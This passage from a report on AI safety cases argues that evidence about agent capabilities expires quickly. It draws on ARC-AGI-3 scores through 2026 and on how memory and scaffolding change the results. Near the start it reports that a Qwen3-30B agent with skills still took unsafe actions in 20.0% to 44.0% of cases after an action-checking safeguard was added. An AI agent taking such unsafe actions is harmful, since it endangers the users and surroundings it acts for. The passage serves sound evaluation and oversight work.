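If a developer responds by adding a safeguard, the assessor should test it with memory in place too. Zhang and colleagues added a program that checks each proposed action before it runs. With Qwen3-30B and its skills, the rate of unsafe actions fell from 66.2% to 20.0% on computer use but was still 44.0% on simulated housework.

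### How quickly does the evidence expire?

A safety case should change with the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes it as a document that covers a system from the start of development to its retirement. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar games, show how quickly a claim about what AI agents cannot do can become false.

In the test described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses from a few actions. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so the agent has to learn as it plays. Ten members of the public tried every game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished.

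The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is:

score = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, an agent that matched the person's efficiency on the first level but finished no others would score 6.7%. The best frontier model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% overall, so it made very little progress in most games.

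Eight months later, a model had reached 100%. The table gives some of the scores in between, as percentages. The standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. An adapted set-up also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and summarises long histories, using features its developer designed.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
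| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The July figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the 100% figure and notes that it depended on the special set-up. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes the 70.3% figure.

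Suppose a developer had argued in March that frontier models could not learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, and had planned to review the claim after a year. The claim would have been clearly false by July. A claim about one particular model can stay true for longer, because not every model improves when the frontier does. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% in October and Inkling 2 Small at 2.6% in November.

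But evidence about a particular model can also expire without any change to its weights. The standard set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old context, the score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. (The title of OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* implies a smaller increase, so the two figures may not come from the same games.)

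The set-up mattered even more with GPT-6 Astra. At the lowest reasoning setting above "none", the model scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% in the adapted one. The adapted runs cost about $21,000, compared with $38,000 for the standard runs. If the danger threshold had been 80%, GPT-6 Astra would have scored below it at every reasoning setting in the standard set-up and above it at every setting in the adapted one.

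ARC Prize reports the two set-ups separately because they serve different purposes. A common, minimal set-up makes comparisons between models fairer. To estimate an upper bound on an agent's performance, the assessor needs to test it with the software that makes it strongest.

An assessor who must rule out one specific danger should count results achieved with software built for the particular task. *ARC-AGI-3* reasonably excludes such software from its official scores, because the benchmark is meant to measure general intelligence, not the ingenuity of whoever wrote the software. But in March, software that researchers had built while studying a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, its score stayed at 0%. An attacker who cares about one target would be satisfied with the first result.

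ARC-AGI-3 is a limited guide to dangerous capabilities. Its games are predictable and have fixed goals, and a person can finish most of them in a few minutes, so they don't test what an agent learns over weeks. Some of the improvement in scores may also come from training on similar games, which the benchmark's designers believe happened with its two predecessors. Dangerous skills could improve more slowly or more quickly than the scores.

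A fixed review date is therefore weak protection. The developer should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the memory software or the tools, and before any agent has more experience than the test covered. *Safety case template for frontier AI* calls for written procedures for revising the case when circumstances change and for taking the system offline quickly if the case is failing. For agents with memory, the revision procedure could include regular tests on copies of the agents that have been in use the longest, with their users' permission. These agents may have had experience that nobody thought to include in tests before release.
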